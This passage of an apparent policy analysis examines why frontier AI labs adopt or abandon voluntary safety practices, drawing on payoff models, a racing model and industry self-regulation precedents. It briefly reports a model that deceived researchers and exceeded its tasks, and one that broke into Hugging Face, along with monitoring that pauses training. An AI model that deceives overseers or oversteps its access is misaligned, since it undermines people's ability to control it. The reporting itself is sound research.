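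Timing suggests that authority influenced the later frameworks more than imitation did. Companies copying a respected peer could have published at any time after September 2023, but half of the twelve published in the month of the deadline. Governments may also have influenced the early frameworks. OpenAI published its framework a month after the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England, and leading companies had published statements of their safety policies before that summit.

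The Seoul text could also explain some of what the frameworks have in common. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* reports that each company promised to set out thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Yet METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Several companies seem to have left out part of what they signed, though they could conceivably have defined their thresholds by something other than capabilities.

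Companies had a deadline for publishing frameworks, but none for publishing detailed specifications of how their models should behave. Two respected companies published specifications anyway. Anthropic released a constitution for its models in May 2023, and OpenAI released a similar document, its Model Spec, a year later. The other seven companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index had no detailed specification, although Meta had promised one, which suggests that companies do not readily copy the leaders.

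An invitation from governments was not enough either. In February 2025 the G7 countries launched a voluntary questionnaire about safety practices, whose answers are published. Of the index's six companies based in G7 countries, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind responded. By contrast, companies signed the Seoul commitments by name and agreed to a deadline, which made it easy to see who was late. Even so, eight of the twenty companies had not published a full framework by the end of 2025, ten months after the deadline.

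The evidence suggests that imitation and shared advice explain a good part of the first few frameworks, and that the Seoul deadline explains most of the rest. Frameworks published since the start of 2026 are weaker evidence of imitation, because California's legal requirement to publish one took effect then. The European Union's code of practice also asks for one. But imitation may have helped to produce California's law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the American state bills that passed were modest ones that mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding bills failed. If imitation did help, the early labs may have influenced legislators more than they influenced each other.

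### System cards

System cards have a longer history that is easier to trace. In 2019, researchers mostly at Google proposed that developers publish a short "model card" with each model, describing its intended uses and how well it worked for different groups of people. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic published a model card for Claude 2 that July. Some of these documents now run to well over a hundred pages. "Card" is an odd name for a document that long, so it's unlikely that several labs chose it independently.

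Labs use the same name for their cards, but the contents still differ, and each lab chooses most of what it measures. A lab can copy a card's format in an afternoon, though the tests behind it may take months.

Stelling and colleagues give an example of how weak the practice can be. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed the company to share its test results. It published a card the following month, after people had been using the model for weeks. Google DeepMind publishes cards although its framework doesn't commit it to do so, so someone who read only the two frameworks would have guessed wrong about both companies.

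### Copying the document or the conduct

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal rules to look legitimate while working much as before. A safety framework would be a good candidate because it takes little effort to write, and outsiders can easily see that it exists but struggle to check whether anyone follows it.

Many of the frameworks also make few commitments firm enough for a company to break. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The scores were low partly because the benchmark is demanding for a young industry, and partly because companies often used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for their most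 important decisions, including whether to pause.

The scores measure only what companies wrote, and outsiders have little evidence about what companies do. The Future of Life Institute's index describes Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented, but it relies on the company's own survey answer. Careful observers have disagreed even about whether a framework exists, so they are unlikely to know how well a company follows one. An earlier table in the institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed Z.ai's framework as published and partly implemented. Stelling and colleagues found no such framework a month later, and the 2026 index lists it as unpublished, so the earlier entry was presumably a mistake.

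Evidence about specific actions is more useful, and some of it is discouraging. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the UK's testing institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

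On the other hand, some expensive safeguards have spread. In May 2025 Anthropic began using stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse, including classifiers, programs that scan users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic reports that some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers. OpenAI, for instance, applied its own stronger biological safeguards to a new agent that July. But this may not be imitation, because both companies' models were becoming more capable in biology at about the same time, which gave each company its own reason to act.

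Companies can also do more than their written policies require. When Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies, none had promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Less than a year later, Anthropic let METR disclose anything the company removed from the November review. This went beyond what Anthropic's 2025 framework required, so a researcher who only counted written commitments would have missed the change.

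A practice is also more likely to last if labs actually carry it out. A lab has something to lose by stopping once it has hired biologists, built classifiers and trained its staff to use them. If it has only published a document, it can abandon the practice without changing anything it does, and might not even need to withdraw the document.

### Can copying move the leaders?

Cihon has argued that standards improve the practices of lagging companies more readily than those of leading ones. Leading companies usually develop the best practices, and standards then spread them to the rest. This seriously limits what standards can do for AI safety, because the leading labs are likely to build the most dangerous models first.

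Even minimum safety practices have improved unevenly across companies. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, two of which had signed the Seoul commitments.

One reply to Cihon is that no lab leads on everything. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best existing promise on every criterion would score 54 percent, 20 points more than Anthropic. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score came from a company outside the five leading labs. G42, for example, promised annual external audits and set up a dedicated risk committee, and NVIDIA promised regular safety drills. A standard that combined the best of these promises would require more of every lab, including the leaders. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic, one of those leaders, has committed to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards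 if strong evidence shows they are more effective and the cost is comparable.

This reply has two problems. Stelling and colleagues point out that companies with less capable models may find ambitious promises easier to make, since they face less pressure to carry them out. NVIDIA's drills might also be harder to keep up in a lab racing to release the world's most capable model.

The other problem is that labs can copy only what already exists. The gap between typical and best practice is widest in governance, where companies can borrow risk committees and internal audits from banks and airlines. The frameworks are much weaker on preventing a model from escaping its developers' control. The median score for safeguards against this was 6 percent, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do. A standard could require every lab to do that research, but labs cannot copy a reliable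 safeguard until someone develops one.

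## Why a lab may abandon a practice its rivals keep

A lab may adopt a practice by copying others, but it must then decide at each release whether to keep it. The main argument against lock-in has three premises. First, a safety practice burdens the lab, for example by taking staff time, using computing power or delaying a launch. Second, much of the benefit goes to people outside the lab. Third, the practice is no more worthwhile for a lab when its rivals use it too. If all three premises are true, a lab that would gain by dropping the practice can drop it, however many rivals keep it.

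### The condition for keeping a practice

Each premise is a matter of degree, so it helps to combine them. A lab that considers only its own interests will keep a practice if

private benefit + own share of reduced risk + (compatibility gain per other adopter × number of other adopters) + avoided penalty ≥ cost.

The private benefit is whatever the lab gains from the practice regardless of what other labs do, such as a model that customers like better. The lab's share of the reduced risk is separate because a catastrophe caused by one lab's model would probably hurt the whole industry, and a self-interested lab counts only the harm to itself. The penalty is whatever a customer, insurer or government would impose on a lab that stopped. The cost includes only what the lab would spend to continue the practice, not what it has already spent.

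Suppose there are five labs, and a practice costs each of them 10 per release, in arbitrary units. It has a private benefit of 4, and each lab that uses it reduces risk by an amount worth 3 to every lab. One lab's adoption is then worth 4 + (5 × 3) = 19 to the group, almost twice its cost. But the adopter itself gets only 4 + 3 = 7, so it does better by leaving. If all five keep the practice, each ends up with 19 − 10 = 9. A lab that leaves while the others stay gets 12, because it still benefits from their caution. If everyone leaves, they all get nothing. (These figures ignore the public, who might gain far more than the labs, but a self-interested lab would ignore that too.)

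The table shows three changes that would keep the practice in use.

| Change to the example | Value of keeping the practice if the other four labs keep it | Value if no other lab keeps it | Result at a cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 | Every lab drops it |
| Compatibility gain of 1 per other adopter | 11 | 7 | A lab keeps it if at least three others do |
| Penalty of 3 for leaving | 10 | 10 | Every lab keeps it, but only just |
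| Private benefit of 11 instead of 4 | 14 | 14 | Every lab keeps it |

Only the compatibility gain produces lock-in, because a lab would keep the practice if the others did but would not start it alone. The practice would survive if one lab dropped it, but not if two did. With the penalty or the larger private benefit, each lab would make the same choice whatever the others did. Every lab would adopt a practice with a private benefit above 10, even if labs did not care about catastrophic risk, but the practice would not be locked in.

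Labs might also sustain the practice if each keeps it only as long as all the others do. A lab that abandoned it would gain 3 at one release, but the others would then stop too, and it would lose 9 at every later release. Few labs that expected to stay in business would accept that. In principle, then, a practice could be self-enforcing without any compatibility gain.

This requires labs to see whether their rivals are keeping the practice, which is difficult for tests that take place inside a company. Labs must also care about later releases, and they may not if they expect the next model to decide who leads the industry. An explicit agreement would help but could create legal problems. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists a joint pause at agreed safety thresholds as one way labs could cooperate, and warns that fear of antitrust action,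 even if unfounded, may deter labs from cooperating.

### What labs gain from safety

The premise that most of the benefit goes to others is weakest where an unsafe model is also a bad product. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. Such a model would also be a bad product, because few companies would want to give it access to their files.

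OpenAI still gave up a lot by shelving the model, which it had planned to launch in October and which looked likely to be much better at working without human help. But it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so it already had a strong model to sell.

Labs also want to avoid failures that damage their own business. In August 2026, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* described OpenAI's response after one of its models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. New monitoring tools must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Unless staff establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or test. The monitoring increases the computing needed for development by about 20 percent, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.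 OpenAI said it would not pass the cost directly to customers. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, so they have reason to take the same precautions whether or not OpenAI keeps its own.

Safety may also help labs attract and keep staff, though the evidence for this is thinner. Felstead cites a report that Meta hired one Apple researcher with a pay package worth more than $200 million. If a reputation for caution helped a lab keep even one such person, that could be worth the cost of a lot of testing. Many researchers evidently care about safety. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic wrote that many of its employees and some of its senior leaders had signed a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of AI development. But because the letter asked for coordination, the signatures don't show that staff would prefer an employer that slowed down alone.

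These benefits are much larger for some practices than for others. Cihon argued that the less a practice has to do with selling a product, the less the market will support it. Training on human feedback improves the product customers buy. A biology test has less to do with sales, and checks on a model that a lab uses only for its own research have even less, because nobody buys that model. Cihon thought a safety standard for basic research was unlikely to develop without a concerted effort by the AI community.

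OpenAI's new monitoring is a partial exception, since it covers models in training, but the company introduced it only after a break-in.

Cihon's own counterexample is ISO 14001, a standard for managing a company's effects on the environment. Certification can cost more than $100,000 per site and does little for the product, yet by 2017 there were more than 360,000 certificates in 171 countries. Companies paid largely to improve their reputation with environmental regulators. So a company can benefit from a practice that has little to do with sales, if someone with power over the company values it. Cihon credits the standard with spreading good practice among middling companies, but not with solving the larger environmental problems.

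### Racing for the lead

For many practices, the biggest drawback is reaching the market later than rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power goes toward making its models more capable. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the rest serves customers.

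A faster lab arrives sooner but gives safety researchers less time to learn how to control each new level of capability, which raises the risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the business of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps its business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership worth half of the industry's total value. Arriving first doesn't guarantee the prize, but a one-year lead makes a lab's odds of beating a given rival to it 2.5 times as high.

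Gan then asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the industry's danger before a lab would accept it. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when both are small. Three labs acting as one would accept a month's delay if it lowered the hazard by 0.0025, just enough to offset receiving their profits later. A racing lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, which triples this figure to 0.0075. The chance of taking the prize from a rival adds another 0.075, for a total of about 0.083. A racing lab therefore rejects many delays that would benefit the three labs as a group.

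| | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If only one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This drop is about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule achieves.

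The model also supports the premise that a lab does not benefit from holding back just because its rivals do. A one-month lead improves a lab's odds by the same factor whether its rivals are fast or slow. Even if all three labs slowed down together, each would gain by speeding up again. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold.

Better safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe much less if labs respond by speeding up. If all three labs spent 25 percent of their computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, they would feel safe enough to spend the other 75 percent on capabilities, leaving nothing for customers. The probability of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also limited their speed. Gan applies this to the White House accord that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, which commits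 them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI.

The numbers illustrate the argument but don't measure how hard labs are racing. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capabilities. If the probability of catastrophe were 25 percent, a common rule would still reduce it to about 4 percent. If the probability were below about 12 percent, no contest of this kind would lead labs to race at the assumed speed. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of only 5 to 10 percent, though those estimates cover AI risk in general, not a full-speed takeoff specifically.

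Each lab in the model also chooses one research share for the whole period, so it cannot slow down on condition that others do and speed up if they cheat. Real labs can at least try this kind of cooperation, which made restraint self-enforcing in the five-lab example.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written conditions about rivals into their frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, citing a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. Its policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone.

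The policy still promises a delay in two situations, both involving models that could largely automate AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

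Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, or in which Anthropic can't tell whether any competitor is. Such races may well be the usual case. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The policy says that Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but this leaves the decision to the company.

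OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) said the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

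These clauses fit the earlier point that restraint may be worth more to a lab when its rivals show restraint too. They also resemble the conditional strategy in the five-lab example, but that strategy deters departures only if it has a clear trigger that rivals can see. Anthropic has to judge whether its evidence about every competitor is strong enough, and OpenAI has to judge whether another company's safeguards are comparable. A rival could not easily predict either decision, so the clauses probably do more to permit a departure than to prevent one.

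A lab may also loosen a commitment for reasons other than competition. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six because, it said, the shorter interval had led its teams to test often instead of improving their methods. In May 2025, the month it began applying its stronger safeguards, it narrowed the related security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, saying the dangers involved didn't call for that protection. It has tightened other rules. In April 2026, for example, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports.

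Outsiders can find it hard to tell a technical correction from a retreat. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments in February, and that some now consider any lab's safety promises worthless. If that view spread, labs would get less credit for making promises and lose less by breaking them, so they would benefit less from having a framework at all.

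### Restraint that no promise required

In February, Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow development without help from regulators. On November 30, Amodei nevertheless announced that Anthropic had delayed the main phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Since he also described a close race, the promise about having a clear lead does not seem to have required the delay.

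This is evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which a lab always takes any advantage it can get. But part of the benefit went to the lab itself. A lab's parameters are among its most valuable property, and a thief could use them to compete with it. Anthropic also kept its existing products on sale during the delay.

Gan's model gives another reason why a lab may accept a short delay. A racing lab has already slowed to the point where it would lose about as much as it gained from another month's delay, so a small further delay makes little difference to its prospects. If Anthropic were one of three evenly matched labs and finished six weeks later, its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33 to about 31 percent. At the level of danger that Gan assumes, the reduced risk would make up for most of that loss. This reasoning doesn't extend to a delay of several years,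 so a lab that accepts short delays may still be racing and may not accept long ones.

A voluntary delay is also hard for other labs to rely on. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Fortune in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". OpenAI's cancelled release and Anthropic's delay were both costly, but neither is a safety practice yet, because neither commits the company to do the same next time.

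### The chemical industry's experiment

AI labs are too new to show what happens to voluntary practices over a decade, but the chemical industry has a longer record. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Most people did not distinguish between companies, so even a careful company suffered for the failures of others. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded by making a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership.

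The programme's ten principles and six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could in theory comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The programme did not require outside checks, and during its first decade the association expelled no company for failing to follow the codes.

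In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether this had worked. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 American chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business. Then they compared the plants of member companies (130 companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996) with the rest.

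Large and well-known companies were more likely to be members, as expected if they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were also more likely to be members. After the programme began, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period and improved faster after 1990, but the faster improvement came from non-members.

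None of King and Lenox's tests showed that membership helped, but their finding that members did worse than non-members is less certain. When they compared each company only with its own record, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That comparison depends on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

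King and Lenox explain the result partly by noting that the programme protected a shared reputation, which a company could benefit from without polluting less. Membership may even have hidden bad companies by making them look like good ones. In terms of the payoff condition, companies kept their membership because it had a private benefit and cost little. Cutting emissions cost more, and a company could stay a member without doing it because nobody checked.

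By 2002 the industry had replaced Responsible Care's old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* reports that King came to think effective programmes usually need impartial checks and some form of outside coercion.

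Like the early version of Responsible Care, frontier safety frameworks began as voluntary programmes in which companies set their own requirements. But there are only a few frontier labs, so each bears a larger share of any damage to the industry than a typical chemical company did. King and Lenox note that DuPont and similar companies had so much at stake that joining made sense even if others took advantage of their efforts. A leading AI lab may be in a similar position.

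The labs are also harder to judge. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because the government had required factories to report their emissions since 1987. No comparable record exists of how thoroughly AI labs test their models.

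## Buyers, insurers, industry bodies and regulators as enforcers

In its first decade, Responsible Care did not punish chemical companies that ignored its codes. An outsider who can punish companies for dropping a practice gives them a reason to keep it. In the example of five labs, a practice cost each lab 10 and was worth only 7 to it, so a penalty of 3 for leaving was just enough to keep the practice in use.

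That penalty was the same no matter how many labs kept the practice. Suppose instead that a lab that drops the practice loses 1 for each other lab that keeps it. Keeping the practice is then worth 7 + 4 = 11 if all four others keep it, but only 7 + 2 = 9 if two do. The practice would survive one departure but not two, just as it did with a compatibility gain. So enforcement can work like a network effect if the penalty grows the more other labs keep the practice. The enforcer also has to find out that a lab has dropped the practice, which is often the harder part.

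### Buyers

ISO 9000 is a family of quality management standards. To get certified, a company pays an independent auditor to check that it has procedures for tasks such as correcting faults, and that it follows them. More than 500,000 sites were certified by the end of 2003. Compatibility does not explain this adoption, since a bolt from an uncertified factory fits just as well.

In *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* (2006), Charles Corbett examined one explanation for how the certification spread. According to this account, European companies sought certification first and then demanded it from their suppliers, including those abroad. Once the standard had reached a new country, it spread to firms there that did not export to Europe. Corbett checked the separate claims in this account against a survey of firms in nine countries, and the results were consistent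 with certification spreading from customers to suppliers. However, exporters may differ from other firms in ways that lead them to certify early, so the pattern doesn't prove that customers' demands were the cause.

Isin Guler, Mauro Guillén and John Muir Macpherson reached a compatible conclusion in 2002, using data on 85 countries from 1993 to 1998. They found that governments and foreign multinationals were the main sources of pressure to certify, and that firms also imitated competitors in countries with similar trading positions.

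Pressure from buyers can grow as more suppliers get certified, because insisting on a certificate then rules out fewer of them. A buyer who insists on one rules out eight of ten suppliers when two are certified, but only one when nine are. More buyers can then insist, and the tenth supplier loses more business by remaining uncertified.

AI buyers could do the same. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies a similar approach to organisations that develop or use AI. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. But the standard largely lets each organisation decide which risks matter and how to test for them. A lab could probably drop a biology test and keep its certificate if it followed its own procedure for making that decision. Buyers would have to ask about the test itself, and few have much reason to.

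Governments are an exception, since they would have to deal with the consequences of an attack. Federal guidance from December 2025 tells American agencies to ask sellers of language models for documents such as model or system cards. But the guidance is meant to keep politically biased models out of government, and an agency could follow it without looking at any biology results.

A powerful buyer can also punish a lab for keeping a restriction. In early 2026 the US Defense Department moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. Similar limits at other labs might not have helped Anthropic unless they had left the department with no other supplier.

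### Insurers

An insurer can enforce a safety practice by raising its price, refusing cover or refusing to pay a claim. Multi-factor authentication, in which users log in with a password and something else, such as a code from a phone, was already common when losses from ransomware rose sharply around 2020. Many cyber insurers then made it a condition of cover.

Insurers can rely on what customers declare and investigate only after a loss, which is much cheaper than regular audits. In 2022, the insurer Travelers asked a federal court to cancel a policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication when it applied, and the two sides soon agreed to cancel the policy.

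Enforcement by insurers works less well for frontier labs. A cyber insurer has thousands of customers and can see from their claims which precautions reduce losses. There are perhaps ten frontier labs, and there have been no claims from the kind of biological attack their tests are meant to prevent. An insurer might still require whatever most labs already do, since it would lose few customers that way, but it would be guessing how much those practices reduce losses.

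Insurers also care only about losses they would have to pay. Suppose a lab has $500 million of cover and an attack would cause $100 billion of damage. A test that made the attack slightly less likely would be worth 200 times as much to society as to the insurer.

Many insurers now seem more interested in avoiding AI risks than in managing them. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, had asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. A few specialists do insure AI risks. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, has written its own standard for AI agents and links insurance to it. Its customers are mostly businesses that sell or use agents, so it has more influence over what those agents do than over how a frontier lab tests its models for pathogen-related risks.

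### Courts and common practice

A court can make a lab pay for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. When judges and juries decide what is reasonable, they often look at what others in the same business do. A lab that skipped a test nearly all its rivals ran would therefore find it harder to defend its decision than one that skipped a rare test.

To see how this could hold a practice in place, suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $200 million of harm that a test would have prevented. A court might find a lab negligent for skipping the test 30 percent of the time if few labs run it, and 70 percent of the time if nearly all do. A lab's expected liability from skipping the test then rises from $0.6 million to $1.4 million as the practice spreads. Designing and running the test costs $1.1 million, as in the earlier illustration, so the test is worth running only once most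 rivals run it.

The leading American case suggests that labs could not count on protecting themselves by all dropping the test together. In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges north from Virginia when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio forecasts had warned of bad weather, and other tugs that received them had taken shelter. The two tugs had no working receivers, and most tug owners did not yet supply them. Judge Learned Hand held in 1932 that the lack of a general custom was no excuse, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

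A similar argument has succeeded against doctors, though courts usually give more weight to custom when judging them. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), eye specialists had not given a young patient a routine glaucoma test because only about one person in 25,000 under 40 has the disease. Washington State's Supreme Court found them negligent anyway because the test was simple, cheap and harmless. A lab that skipped a $100,000 test for a catastrophic danger might lose on the same reasoning. It would have a better defence if it had skipped a precaution that would have delayed a major launch by six months.

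Departing from common practice can count against a lab, but following it does not fully protect the lab. This helps safety because it discourages labs from dropping a shared practice, while labs that rely on a weak one remain exposed.

Several obstacles weaken the threat of a lawsuit. The person suing has to show that the test would have prevented the harm, which is difficult if a criminal used several models and a textbook. They can obtain the lab's internal records only after suing. A catastrophe might also bankrupt the lab, leaving it unable to pay full damages. Testing can itself create legal risk, because a lab that found a danger and released the model anyway would look worse than one that never checked. Courts could reduce this problem by treating a failure to check as negligent in itself, but no court seems to have done so for dangerous-capability evaluations.

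### The nuclear operators' institute

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies built one of the strongest systems of industry self-regulation. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. The companies expected that another serious accident anywhere could close all their plants, which is why the political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

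About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who watch operators at work as well as reading documents. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It doesn't publish the ratings, but its president discusses them with the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting, where executives with poor ratings face colleagues whose businesses they are putting at risk.

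The companies face financial pressure as well as embarrassment, because their jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up both pressures with its power to shut a plant down.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO's influence depended on the Commission. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, but the plant hadn't improved enough. In March 1987 the Commission ordered it to close after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO later wrote a scathing assessment for the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left. INPO had understood the problem earlier and in more detail than the Commission, but its criticism had much more effect once the Commission had acted.

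American reactors produced less than 60 percent of their maximum output around 1980 and about 90 percent by the early 2000s. INPO contributed to this improvement, as did stricter regulation and changes of ownership. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. INPO and the Commission's inspectors had both missed the damage for years.

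INPO's system becomes harder to leave as more companies join. Each member adds experienced reviewers and another set of lessons, and a company that was alone in staying out would alarm its insurer and regulator. AI labs would find it hard to share reviewers in this way. For most of INPO's early history, its members sold electricity in separate territories and had few secrets to protect from one another, but an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn things very valuable to OpenAI. An AI equivalent would probably need its own permanent reviewers, so new members would bring money and cases to learn from, but not more reviewers.

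### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed but not yet set up a body provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 called for an organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. According to The Straits Times, Hassabis said its funding should "likely mostly come from industry", to pay for talented staff and computing power. In the same month, the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would work with the industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

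Officials circulated a draft executive order for a new federal AI regulator, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese account of The Information's later reporting, attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry first.

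The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how labs should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and certify auditors. As of September, the working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself, or how it would divide testing with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. 李 also reports that the membership rules were undecided. The group expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of assessments, though the standards might later cover them if their models became capable enough.

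Stan notes that the plan set out no enforcement powers. This is a large gap in a body supposedly modelled on FINRA, as the comparison below shows.

| | INPO | FINRA | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Every American nuclear operator | Nearly all brokers who deal with the public, by law | Three founders; other members undecided |
| What it can observe | Staff at work inside each plant | Firms' records and trading | Undecided |
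| How it punishes | Ratings that affect insurance and reputation | Fines, suspensions and expulsion | Not set out |
| Regulator in reserve | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Securities and Exchange Commission | None with a formal role |

A broker expelled from FINRA generally can't stay in business, whereas under present plans a lab could leave the Standards Authority and keep selling its models. But its departure would be public, and insurers and buyers might find it easy to ask for an audit by a certified auditor. The lab's absence would become more noticeable as more members joined.

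Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, defend private standards even without legal force, arguing that the people closest to a technology can write better rules and revise them faster than a legislature, and that standards cross borders easily. They accept that companies may ignore voluntary standards or write them to suit themselves, but think good design and government support can manage both problems. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, is less hopeful, concluding from financial crises that self-regulatory bodies can play only a narrow role and cannot replace public oversight.

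INPO's record gives some support to both sides. Its reviewers knew more about running a plant than most government inspectors did, as Mueller and Yoo would expect. But at Peach Bottom, their knowledge was not enough to bring about change until the government closed the plant.

### The antitrust objection

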